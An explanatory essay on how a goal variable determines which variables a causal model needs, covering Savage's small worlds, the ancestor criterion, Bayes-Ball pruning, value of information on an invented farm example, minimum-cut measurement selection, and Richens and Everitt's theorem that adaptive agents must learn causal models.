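# How a goal determines which variables belong in a model

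## The problem and the rule

A model represents part of the world with a limited set of variables, such as the price of a house or whether a patient recovered, and the modeller has to choose which ones to include. One rule for choosing them starts from a goal variable, the quantity the modeller wants to predict or influence. The modeller includes every variable that affects the goal variable, directly or through a chain of other variables, and may add variables that merely correlate with those causes if they are easier to observe. This rule can be called the ancestor criterion, because in a diagram of causes and effects, a variable's direct and indirect causes are its ancestors.

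Modellers need a rule like this because any situation has indefinitely many variables. A model of tonight's road accidents could include the rain, the colour of every car and the position of Jupiter. Accuracy alone is no reason to exclude Jupiter, because with unlimited data and computing power, an extra variable never makes the best available prediction worse. The modeller can always give it zero weight. Someone who cared only about accuracy, and not about the time and computing power a large model takes to use, would end up including every variable.

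A modeller also cannot shorten the list of variables without some idea of what the model is for. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, face this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A designer can make the reward depend on anything, such as giving it only if the program opens a certain door when the clock shows 1 pm. A program that must be ready for every possible reward therefore has to keep every variable, including the clock. Wang and colleagues get a smaller model only by assuming that few rewards will involve variables that the program can neither control nor use to predict what it controls.

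### Savage's small worlds

Savage encountered the problem in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) while developing what became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In that theory, a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good its outcomes would be. The person must first decide how much of the world to include in the model. Suppose they care only about the one brown egg in a dozen. A model of that egg alone has two states, good and rotten. A model of the whole dozen has 2^12 = 4,096 states, and the brown egg is rotten in 2^11 = 2,048 of them. In principle, the larger model does no harm, because it only adds distinctions that make no difference to this person.

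Savage reasoned that if larger worlds are harmless, one could always take the entire history of the universe as the world and choose a single policy for the rest of one's life. Savage thought this ridiculous and believed that people could not plan even a picnic that way. So people isolate a small world and decide within it. Savage was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and attributed the choice to judgment and experience, adding that people in practice agree about it fairly well.

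The book's later example of buying a car comes closer to giving a criterion than this disclaimer suggests. Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The simplest model treats the enjoyment from each option as certain. But the convertible makes up for its fragility only if Jones gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm. An illness in the family would make either car a mistake, and heavy inflation would make almost any durable purchase a good idea. Savage's point was that supposedly sure outcomes involve a lot of uncertainty. The omitted variables are also alike in that each affects how well the purchase turns out for Jones.

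Later writers disagree about what a small world is. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that economists forgot Savage's restriction and began applying the theory everywhere. For Binmore, a world is small enough when a person can work out in advance what they would believe after every possible piece of news, and can remove the inconsistencies. This tests only size, so a world can pass and still contain the wrong variables. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats small worlds as frameworks that the analyst constructs. An analysis inside one is then an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be poor. If Shafer is right, the analyst has to defend the choice of variables separately.

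### Causal graphs

Causal graphs, which Savage did not use, make it possible to state such a defence precisely. In a causal graph an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and the arrows never form a loop. An invented riverside town will serve as an example:

```
Rain → Wet road → Road accidents
Rain → Road accidents     (through poor visibility)
Street lighting → Road accidents
Rain → River level → Ferry delay
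Engine condition → Ferry delay
```

The terms for relations in a causal graph come from family trees. Wet road is a parent of road accidents because an arrow leads directly from one to the other. Rain is an ancestor of ferry delay, and ferry delay is a descendant of rain, because a chain of arrows leads from rain to ferry delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If someone inserts tyre grip between wet road and accidents, wet road may stop being a parent of accidents, but it remains an ancestor. This is one reason to state a selection rule in terms of ancestors.

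Observing a variable differs from intervening on it. In the Encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. A low flame is evidence that the gas is low, but setting the flame low by other means produces rare meat without changing the gas level. An intervention overrides the usual causes of one variable and leaves every other mechanism alone, so its effects follow the arrows forward to that variable's descendants and never backward to its causes. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x. Ordinary scientific language often blurs this distinction, and Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, warn that researchers use the word "control" for both observing and intervening.

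A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, rain raises the river and causes accidents, so the river level and the number of accidents rise and fall together even though neither affects the other.

A collider is a variable with two causes. Those causes may be unrelated until someone observes the collider. *Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a chapter of an online data-analysis textbook, gives the example of hiring. Education and experience might be unrelated among applicants, but if both help a person get the job, then among people who got it, those with little experience will tend to have more education. In an example from Greenland and Pearl, A and B are independent, each equal to 0 or 1, and C = A + B. Among the cases where C = 1, the value of A determines the value of B.

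These patterns combine into a general test called d-separation. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. It is closed if it contains an observed variable between the two that is not a collider, or a collider that is unobserved and has no observed descendants. Otherwise it is open. If a set of observed variables closes every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set. In the town, rain d-separates river level from road accidents, so once you know how hard it rained, the height of the river gives you no further information about accidents. An open path allows a correlation but doesn't guarantee one, because influences along two paths can cancel.

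### The ancestor criterion

Under the ancestor criterion, the model contains the goal variable Y, all of its ancestors, An(Y), and any proxy that is correlated with an ancestor and easier to observe than that ancestor.

The reason for stopping at ancestors is that changing anything else cannot change the goal. Effects of an intervention reach only descendants. If X is not an ancestor of Y, then Y is not a descendant of X, and so P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y) for every value x. The town could pump the river dry on a wet night and have just as many accidents. (The same structure allows a modeller to compute the probabilities of Y from its ancestors alone, provided that nobody has observed anything outside them.)

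A variable can also belong in the model as a proxy for something unmeasured. Suppose the town has a river gauge but no rain gauge. High water makes it more probable that heavy rain has fallen, and heavy rain makes accidents more probable, so the river level helps predict accidents. Once someone measures the rain itself, the river level no longer helps, because rain d-separates it from accidents.

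The criterion gives different models of the same town for different goals. A road planner who wants to reduce accidents keeps rain, wet road and street lighting. A ferry operator who wants to reduce delays keeps rain, river level and engine condition. Only rain is in both models. The operator needs river level because it causes delays, but in the planner's model it could at most stand in for rain.

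No single text seems to have introduced the criterion. Researchers in several fields arrived at versions of it, and the closest formal statement comes from reinforcement learning. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) wanted programs to ignore features of their surroundings that are irrelevant to the task, as a dish-washing robot can ignore the kitchen wallpaper. Roughly, they define a good summary of situations as one that treats two as the same only if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each summarised situation next. They prove that one can get such a summary by keeping the variables that directly affect the reward, along with all of their ancestors, and discarding the rest.

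Adding the ancestors matters because the program's goal is total reward over time. In CartPole, a standard test in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at any given moment, but predicting later rewards also requires both velocities. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, contrasts this with ordinary regression, where the variables to include are the target's parents. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and equate the reward's ancestors with the smallest summary that preserves the value of acting optimally. According to *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent required to cope with change must have learned the causal structure upstream of its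 utility.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem supports only part of the criterion, though, because they assume that the program's observations fully determine the underlying state, with no hidden causes. Proxies are useful precisely when that assumption fails, so the case for including them depends on the d-separation argument.

The criterion can also keep more variables than a modeller needs, because every ancestor has ancestors of its own. The causes of rain, for example, go back a very long way. For prediction, the modeller can stop at a variable's parents, because once those are known, more distant ancestors add no information. Shalizi (2012), in *Graphical Causal Models*, repeats the standard example of a flame, which burns cotton whether it came from a match or a lighter. A modeller can also leave out a cause that never varies. Oxygen is an ancestor of the flame in the grill, but the Stanford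 Encyclopedia of Philosophy omits it from the model and assumes that there is enough, an assumption that fails where the air is thin.

The rule does not settle two choices. The first is how finely to measure each variable. If the town records only whether it rained, and not how much, rain no longer fully separates river level from accidents, so the river gauge becomes informative again. The second is which variables to consider. The rule sorts only the variables already on the graph, so it cannot select a cause that nobody has thought of. For these choices, the modeller still has to rely on judgment and experience, as Savage said.

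### Predicting, influencing and estimating an effect

So far "goal" has covered different tasks, which call for different variables. *Goodness of fit is not the objective in causal-first projects* illustrates the difference with advertising. A shop might ask who will buy, or what would change if it showed people the ad. The customers most likely to buy may be people who would have bought without seeing the ad.

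Predicting the goal variable means finding its probability given what one has observed. Any stable correlation helps, whichever way the causal arrows point. According to Shalizi, once a modeller knows the goal's parents, its children, and its children's other parents, every other variable is redundant. The ancestor criterion can miss some of these variables. Suppose the town counts ambulance calls as a proxy for accidents. Heart attacks also lead to ambulance calls, but they are not ancestors of accidents and need not correlate with them, so the criterion gives no reason to include them. Yet forty calls in a night suggest more accidents if there were two heart attacks that night than if there were thirty. Keeping the ancestors of every proxy, as well as those of the goal, fixes this problem.

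To influence the goal variable, one needs variables that can be changed to affect it, and predictive power is a poor guide to which ones those are. River level predicts accidents but is useless as a means of reducing them. If the street lights have never failed, the town's records contain no correlation between lighting and accidents, so a purely predictive model would drop lighting, even though switching the lights off could cause many accidents. The ancestor criterion is best suited to models meant for influencing the goal variable.

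Estimating the effect of one variable on the goal is a still narrower task. The planner might ask how many accidents the wet road surface causes, which means comparing P(accidents | do(wet road = yes)) with P(accidents | do(wet road = no)). Comparing wet nights with dry ones gives the wrong answer because rain also reduces visibility, so the planner has to compare wet and dry roads at the same level of rain. To estimate the total effect of rain, however, the planner should not hold the road surface fixed, because that would remove part of the effect. Rain and wet road are both ancestors of accidents, so ancestry alone does not determine which variables to hold fixed. The course notes *Variable Selection for Causal Inference* warn more generally that adjusting for a good predictor of the outcome can introduce bias.

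A modeller can check predictions against new data, but *Causal Inference* (2025) emphasises that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond the observed associations. Proxies are also less reliable for judging interventions than for prediction. If the planner has only the river gauge and compares nights with equal river levels, some confounding by rain will usually remain, because the river tracks the rain imperfectly.

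## A farmer's decision worked out on a causal graph

A farmer is deciding whether to water a field. The soil is dry with probability 0.4. If it is dry and the farmer leaves it alone, the crop loses 100 dollars in value. Watering costs 45 dollars and prevents the loss, but achieves nothing on moist soil. Before deciding, the farmer can push a probe into the soil or look for wilting leaves. This is an invented case, small enough to work out in full:

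```
Soil moisture → Cost ← Watering
Soil moisture → Leaf wilt ← Leaf disease
Soil moisture → Earthworm count
```

The goal variable is cost, meaning the lost crop plus the price of any watering. Leaf disease makes leaves wilt but does not reduce the yield, and earthworms come to the surface when the soil is moist. The ancestor criterion keeps soil moisture and watering in the model. It allows wilt or earthworms as a proxy for soil moisture, but gives no reason to include leaf disease.

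### Which variables the calculation needs

Every variable in a causal graph has a table of its probabilities given its parents. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. An intervention changes only one of these factors. In the formula used by Smucler and Rotnitzky (2022), in *A note on efficient minimum cost adjustment sets in causal graphical models*, the rule by which somebody now chooses the action replaces the action's old factor, and all the others stay as they were. Once the farmer has settled on a choice a, that factor is simply 1, which leaves:

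```
P(soil, disease, wilt, worms, cost | do(watering = a))
  = P(soil) × P(disease) × P(wilt | soil, disease)
    × P(worms | soil) × P(cost | soil, a)
```

Suppose the farmer has seen wilted leaves and wants the probability of each possible cost. That probability is P(cost, wilt | do(watering = a)) divided by P(wilt | do(watering = a)). To calculate either term, we sum the product over every value of the variables that do not appear in it. The earthworm count appears only in the factor P(worms | soil). For any soil, the probabilities of all possible counts add up to 1, so summing over the counts replaces this factor with 1 and removes the worms from the calculation.

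The same argument works on any causal graph. Let Y be the goal, A the action and E the evidence. We remove the arrows into A, since the action no longer depends on its usual causes. We call a variable surplus if it is not in Y or E and is not an ancestor of either. The children of a surplus variable are also surplus, because otherwise it would be an ancestor of the goal or the evidence. Since the graph has no loops, at least one surplus variable has no children. That variable appears only in its own factor, which sums to 1, so we can delete it and repeat until no surplus variables remain. Therefore P(Y | do(A = a), E = e) depends only on the factors of variables in An(Y) and An(E), counting Y and E themselves. Including An(E) covers evidence like the town's ambulance calls, a proxy with causes of its own.

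Childless variables that are neither goal nor evidence are usually called "barren nodes", a term from Shachter's (1986) work on solving decision problems directly on a graph, *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*. *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* (Baker and Boult, 1990) stresses that barren nodes need not be independent of the goal. For example, the farmer could learn something about the soil, and so about the cost, from an earthworm count. The model can leave out the worms only as long as nobody has counted them.

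### Requisite information

Some ancestors of the evidence can also be pruned. If the farmer has both looked at the leaves and used the probe, the leaves no longer matter, because soil moisture d-separates them from cost. This second round of pruning leaves the requisite information, which is the probability tables and observations that the calculation might need.

Shachter (1998), in *Bayes-Ball*, gives a simple way to find it. Imagine a ball that starts at the goal variable, moves first to its parents, and then travels along arrows in either direction:

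- At an unobserved variable, a ball from a child goes on to all the parents and all the children. A ball from a parent goes on only to the children.
- At an observed variable, a ball from a child stops. A ball from a parent bounces back to all the parents.

Variables whose parents completely determine them need a slightly different rule. The calculation may need the table of any variable that sends the ball up towards its parents. It may need an observation only if the ball reaches the observed variable.

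If the farmer has seen the leaves but not used the probe, the ball goes from cost up to soil moisture, and from there down to earthworms and wilt. Earthworms have no children, so the ball stops there without going back up, and the farmer doesn't need the earthworm table. Wilt is observed, so the ball bounces back up to both of its parents, one of which is leaf disease. The disease table is therefore requisite. If the farmer has used the probe, the ball stops at soil moisture. The farmer then needs only the cost table, and can ignore the leaves, the disease and even the 0.4 probability of dry soil.

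Shachter proves that the procedure finds the requisite sets in time at most proportional to the size of the graph. Baker and Boult prove that pruning both barren and d-separated variables leaves the smallest model obtainable from the graph alone. Particular probabilities can still make a remaining variable useless. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Both coins are causes of winning, but seeing only one leaves the chance of winning at one half, and the player has to see both to know the result.

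### What each observation is worth

Watering is better when 100 × P(dry) exceeds 45, or when P(dry) is above 0.45. With no information, P(dry) is 0.4, so the farmer does not water and expects to lose 40.

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from observing a variable before deciding. If EU(a | x) is the expected utility of action a after seeing X = x, then

```
value of X = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ EU(a | x)  −  maxₐ EU(a)
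```

Before subtracting the price of the observation, this is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they saw.

A farmer with a perfect probe waters only when the soil is dry, for an expected cost of 0.4 × 45 = 18. The information is therefore worth 22. The probe costs 12 to use, so the farmer gains 10. No other observation in this field could be worth more than 22, because the soil is the only source of uncertainty about the cost.

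Leaves wilt with probability 0.9 in dry soil and 0.2 in moist soil, so the farmer will see wilt with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Given wilt, the soil is dry with probability 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the farmer should water. Without wilt, that probability is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the farmer should not water. The expected cost of watering and of dry fields that show no wilt is 0.48 × 45 + 0.04 × 100 = 25.6. Checking the leaves costs another 1.

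| Observation | Expected cost | Price of observing | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | – |
| Soil probe | 18 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Leaf wilt | 25.6 | 1 | 26.6 | 13.4 |

The leaves are the better buy, although they carry less information than the probe and have no effect on the harvest. Using both isn't worthwhile, because once the farmer has looked at the leaves, perfect knowledge of the soil would save only another 7.6 on average. The probe would have to cost less than 8.6 to be a better buy than the leaves.

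### A proxy brings in its own causes

We now add the leaf disease, which affects a fifth of fields, whether the soil is dry or moist. In moist soil, leaves wilt with probability 0.8 if they are diseased and 0.05 if they are not. In dry soil, they wilt with probability 0.9 either way. These figures agree with the earlier ones, because the overall probability of wilting in moist soil is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

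A farmer who has not looked at the leaves gains nothing by learning whether the field is diseased, since the disease is unrelated to soil and yield. Learning this does change the decision of a farmer who has seen wilt. In a healthy field, wilt means the soil is dry with probability 0.92. In a diseased field the probability is 0.43, just below the threshold, so the farmer should not water. The expected cost is 21.55 in healthy fields and 40 in diseased ones, where the farmer never waters. The average is 0.8 × 21.55 + 0.2 × 40 = 25.24, so knowing the disease status saves 0.36.

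Wilt is a collider, so once the farmer has looked at the leaves, the disease belongs in the model as a member of An(E), even though it doesn't cause anything the farmer cares about.

The farmer does not need to diagnose the disease for this, and a diagnosis would not be worth paying more than 36 cents for. The 0.2 figure for wilt in moist soil already allows for the disease on average, which is enough. *About 'Influence'* (Oliehoek, Congeduti and colleagues, 2022) describes a general version of this shortcut. A model can omit unobserved variables without loss if it includes a correct prediction of their influence on the remaining variables. A waiter, for example, has to anticipate when the cook will finish a dish but does not need to know how the cook makes it.

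For a single watering decision, the prediction is one number. Over a season, it would depend on past events, because a farmer who found wilted leaves on moist soil last week should suspect disease this week. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so exact predictions are generally intractable. Oliehoek and colleagues train models to approximate these predictions. In a simulation of nine road intersections, one such model predicted the traffic entering and leaving the central intersection quite accurately from local information.

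The prediction also has to remain correct. If the disease spread to half of all fields, relying on the leaves would cost 32.7 in total, and the probe, at 30, would become the better choice. (Estimates of influenza from web searches ran into a larger version of this problem.)

### A graphical test for value

Calculating these values required a full set of probabilities, but a modeller who has only the graph can still find out which observations might be valuable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses an influence diagram, a graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing.

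We can test any variable X that the decision does not affect. We add an arrow from X to the decision, then check whether X is d-separated from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the decision-maker observes. If it is, observing X has no value, whatever the probabilities. Otherwise, observing X has value for some probabilities.

On the farm, disease passes the test only once the farmer has seen the leaves, because the collider blocks the path from disease to cost while it is unobserved. If the farmer knows the soil moisture, wilt, disease and earthworms all fail. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade. Race has no value to a predictor that uses the high school,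 but it could have value if the designers removed the school from the inputs.

One direction of the proof is short. If X is d-separated from the relevant utilities, the value of X does not change the expected utility of any action, so a decision-maker can pretend that X always takes one particular value and do just as well.

The other direction is harder to prove, because an observation can change the probabilities without changing the best action. When the leaves are not wilted, learning that the field is diseased raises the probability of dry soil from 0.08 to 0.25, but the farmer still should not water. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct probabilities under which observing X changes the best action, since showing that X and the utility are dependent is not enough. On the farm graph, their construction would set soil and disease independently to +1 or −1 with equal probability,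 and set wilt to their product. The farmer earns 1 for an action that matches the soil and loses 1 otherwise. Neither wilt nor disease alone gives any information about the soil, but together they determine it, so a farmer who can see the leaves gains 1 in expected utility by learning the disease status. The same construction works on longer paths with more colliders. The test dates from the 1990s, but Everitt and colleagues identify an error in an earlier attempt to prove this direction and believe theirs is the first correct proof.

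Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results require the causal relationships to be known and do not measure how strong an incentive is. The farmer's disease diagnosis, for instance, passes the test even though it is worth only 36 cents. The test also covers only one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends it to several decisions, provided later decisions can use the important earlier observations. That condition would fail if one worker inspected the leaves and adjusted the irrigation, and a second worker chose the fertiliser without knowing what the first had seen. For such cases, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but does not settle whether the others are.

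### Choosing the cheapest set of measurements

A modeller who picks from many possible measurements one at a time can miss good combinations, even on the farm. Under this method, the modeller buys the measurement that gains the most, then the next best, and stops when no other gains more than it costs. Suppose diagnosing the disease costs 2 and the probe costs 12. A farmer who has just seen wilt would gain only 0.75 from a diagnosis and 11.25 from the probe, so the farmer buys neither and the total cost is 26.6. But the farmer could diagnose every wilted field and use the probe only in the diseased ones, where the probability of dry soil is close to the watering threshold and the probe is worth 23.6. The total cost of this plan is about 25.3.

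*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) gives efficient algorithms for choosing the best variables to measure when the variables form a chain, such as one sensor's hourly temperature readings. The algorithms produce either a fixed set of measurements or a conditional plan like the farmer's, in which each result determines what to measure next. In one experiment, the task was to locate the ends of certain DNA regions by asking an expert about a few positions. With six questions, the optimal method made 25% fewer classification errors than the one-at-a-time method.

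The problem becomes much harder even on simple graphs that aren't chains, such as a single hidden condition with many symptoms that are independent given the condition. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms can produce about a million combinations of results, and the best action may differ between them. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete for such a graph, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Choosing the best set is harder still on slightly more general graphs.

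A modeller can settle for less than the optimum. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005) gives a method with a guaranteed level of performance when the aim is to reduce uncertainty. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. But information can reduce uncertainty without improving a decision, as when the farmer learns about the disease while the leaves look healthy.

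The problem becomes easy again if the modeller accepts only exact substitutes. Acid and de Campos (1996), in *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks*, look for the smallest set of variables that d-separates two others. If a cheap set separates the goal from an expensive variable, the modeller doesn't need to measure the expensive one. Acid and de Campos prove that a separating set with no superfluous members contains only ancestors of the two variables, so the search can ignore everything else. In their 18-variable example, the obvious separating set is the three parents of one of the two variables, but a single variable is enough to separate them.

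Their algorithm treats the search as a flow problem. Each variable is a pipe whose capacity is the cost of measuring it, and connections of unlimited capacity join the pipes. The lowest total cost of blocking enough pipes to stop the flow equals the largest flow the network can carry, which fast algorithms can find. Giving every variable a cost of 1 finds the smallest set. For d-separation, the method requires first discarding the non-ancestors, linking any two variables that share a child, and ignoring the direction of the arrows.

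Smucler and Rotnitzky apply the same idea to medical studies, where a blood test usually costs much more than a clinical examination, which costs more than a survey question. Their algorithm finds the cheapest set of variables that removes confounding and, if several sets tie, picks the one that gives the most precise estimate in large samples. They also show that, with a fixed budget, there may be no affordable set that is best for every probability distribution of the variables.

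Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use maximum flow to choose what to measure when rewarding a program. Their designer starts with a list of outcomes that matter, such as the duration of a car journey, its cost and the passenger's satisfaction. A set of measurements covers an outcome if it includes that outcome, or if the outcome has parents and the set covers all of them. Shi and Knox prove that a set covers all the listed outcomes exactly when it blocks every directed path to them from variables without parents, so the cheapest set is again a minimum cut. For example, if three outcomes cost 5 each to measure and all depend solely on a fourth variable that costs 12, measuring the fourth is cheaper. When the designer does not know all the costs or causal links, Shi and Knox suggest starting from a reasonable set and replacing expensive variables with cheaper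 ancestors, though this is not guaranteed to find the best set.

Under this definition, a variable can stand in for its effects but not for its causes. On the farm, soil moisture and watering together cover cost, but leaf wilt covers only itself, so the method could never choose the farmer's best option. The definition also treats an outcome as accounted for once its causes are, which is safe only if those causes largely determine the outcome. If hail could also destroy the crop and the designer had left it off the graph, a reward based on moisture and watering would be the same for a ruined field as for a healthy one.

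The flow methods are fast because they don't involve comparing the benefit of an imperfect substitute with its price. Leaf wilt is one such substitute, and whether it is worth using depends on how often it misleads the farmer and how much a mistake costs. A modeller who wants to consider such proxies can use the graph to rule out observations that could never help, but then has to calculate the value of the rest.

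## What an agent that adapts to change must know

For a single decision on a known graph, the farmer needed only the ancestors of the goal and of the evidence. But a neighbour who has never heard of leaf disease and waters whenever the leaves wilt does just as well on average, as long as nothing changes. On the earlier figures, if the disease spread to more than about 91% of fields, wilt would be too weak a sign of dry soil to justify watering, but the neighbour would keep watering.

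Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent keeps choosing well through a large enough range of changes, its choices determine a causal model of the variables upstream of its utility. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Their result requires the agent to adapt, which excludes controllers that do the same thing in every situation. Such controllers can satisfy Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls.

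### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns one decision and one utility. An experimenter changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent responds with a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation.

The permitted changes are called local interventions. Each one changes a variable by a fixed rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as making all soil dry or raising every temperature by two degrees. The experimenter can also hide some of the agent's observations, or mix interventions, for example by making one change with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. The experimenter can do all this without knowing the causal graph, which matters because the aim is to discover it.

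Richens and Everitt make two assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any of the utility's other causes. Watering qualifies on the farm graph because it acts directly on cost. It would not qualify if the graph showed watering moistening the soil and moist soil saving the crop.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so at least two probability distributions call for different policies. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and succeed without knowing anything.

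Under these assumptions, for almost all decision problems, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over all the utility's ancestors. "Almost all" means that if someone drew the probabilities and utilities at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an exception would be zero.

"Ancestors" includes more variables here than it did in the ancestor criterion, because whatever the agent observes is a parent of its decision and so an ancestor of the utility. Once the farmer looks at the leaves, wilt and leaf disease are both ancestors of cost. The farmer's calculation produced the same list of variables, and any agent that has to cope with every local change must know them.

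### Finding where a doctor switches drugs

The proof relies on finding the exact point at which the agent changes its decision. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with two treatments and a hidden variable that determines which one works. An invented example with numbers shows how far the method can reach:

```
Earlier antibiotics → Resistant strain → Recovery ← Drug
```

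A doctor can prescribe a standard drug, which cures only the ordinary strain of an infection, or a reserve drug, which cures only the resistant strain. The doctor sees neither the strain nor the patient's history. An observer knows which drug cures which strain and wants to infer the rest of the graph from the doctor's prescriptions alone.

The doctor should prescribe the reserve drug when more than half of infections are resistant. An observer can therefore tell from a single prescription only whether the proportion is above or below half. The observer mixes interventions to find the exact proportion.

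Suppose the observer first arranges for every patient to have taken antibiotics, and the doctor prescribes the reserve drug. The observer then arranges this with probability q, and otherwise makes the infection ordinary. If p is the probability of resistance after antibiotics, the probability of a resistant infection is qp. The observer lowers q until the doctor switches to the standard drug, which happens at qp = 0.5. If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

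Next, the observer arranges for no patient to have taken antibiotics. The doctor now prescribes the standard drug, so the observer mixes in resistant infections instead, and the probability of resistance is qp + (1 − q). The doctor switches drugs at q = 0.714, which gives p = 0.3. Changing only the history lowered the probability of resistance from 0.8 to 0.3, so earlier antibiotics must be a cause of resistance.

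Finally, the observer leaves the patients' histories alone and repeats the first experiment. A switch at q = 0.833 means that normally 60% of infections are resistant. If a fraction h of patients have taken antibiotics, then 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.6, so h = 0.6. The observer has now recovered the whole graph and its probabilities, including the fraction of patients who have taken antibiotics, even though the doctor never sees their histories.

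The general proof works backward from the utility in the same way. Because the utility function is known, the observer can use the switching points to work out the probabilities of its direct causes, then of their causes, and so on. At each step the observer holds fixed every variable off the path being studied, so the equation has only one unknown. To find a variable's parents, the observer sets all the other variables to fixed values, then changes those values one variable at a time. For variables that affect the utility only through what the agent sees, the observer hides all but one of the observations.

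Levine points out that the theorem does not show how, or even whether, the agent represents this model internally. A doctor who looked up every mixture in an enormous table of prescriptions would also pass the test. The table would contain the same information as the causal model, in a much less convenient form. The method also depends on knowing the utility, because otherwise many combinations of goals and beliefs could explain the same behaviour.

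The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from records alone. Suppose a clinic's records show that a trait and a disease tend to occur together. The trait could be a symptom, like a cough, or a cause, like smoking, and only in the second case would removing it make the disease rarer. The same records can fit both causal graphs, so without further assumptions, no method of training on them can guarantee good decisions after every such change. The system that estimated influenza from web searches was fitted only to past correlations, so it had no such guarantee.

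### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents rarely choose perfectly. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. Suppose the doctor tolerates a cure rate up to 10 percentage points below the best available. In the first experiment, the doctor could then switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, and the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89.

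Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the largest possible error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The method can miss weak causal links, but it never adds one that does not exist. For example, if antibiotics raised the probability of resistance only from 0.77 to 0.8, the observer could not distinguish this from no effect, and the recovered graph would omit the link.

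They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the model's errors. This holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, and for a broader class of interventions than the local ones. So in this setting, causal knowledge is necessary and sufficient for adapting well.

To test the extraction method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They randomly chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between the hidden variables. Their simulated agent chose at random between the options whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options, the method found the right direction about 90% of the time,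 compared with 50% for guessing.

These graphs are very small, and the agent was built to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a real decision-maker. The exact theorem also assumes unlimited queries. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how many experiments the method needs if each reveals only one action.

### Ancestors that make no difference

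An agent does not always need to model every ancestor of its utility. Richens and Everitt give an example with the graph X → Y → U, where the utility is U = D + Y and D is the agent's decision. Y varies around an average of zero, and X determines how widely. Changing X makes the utility more or less predictable but never changes its average, so an agent that maximises expected utility can ignore X.

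As written, this example also breaks the second assumption, because the best decision is always the largest available D, whatever Y is. A cleaner example is a farmer deciding whether to plant an extra field. In a calm market, the field earns 10 dollars or loses 30 with equal probability. In a volatile market, it earns 90 or loses 110 with equal probability. Volatility is an ancestor of profit, but it doesn't affect expected profit, which is a loss of 10 dollars in both markets. The farmer should therefore not plant, and does not need to know which kind of market it is.

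Now suppose the government introduces compulsory insurance that covers all losses on a planted field for a premium of 20 dollars:

| Market | Average profit, uninsured | Average profit, insured |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | −10 | −15 |
| Volatile | −10 | 25 |

With insurance, the farmer should now plant in a volatile market. Insurance changes the profit from planting by a fixed rule, so it is a local intervention. A farmer who has to adapt to it needs to know about volatility after all. Whether an agent can ignore an ancestor therefore depends on which changes it will face.

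Exact irrelevance like this requires a coincidence in the numbers, so the theorem can exclude it because it has probability zero. Near-irrelevance is far more common. A cause that shifts expected profit by a few cents is still an ancestor, but the approximate theorem does not require an agent with a few cents of regret to know about it.

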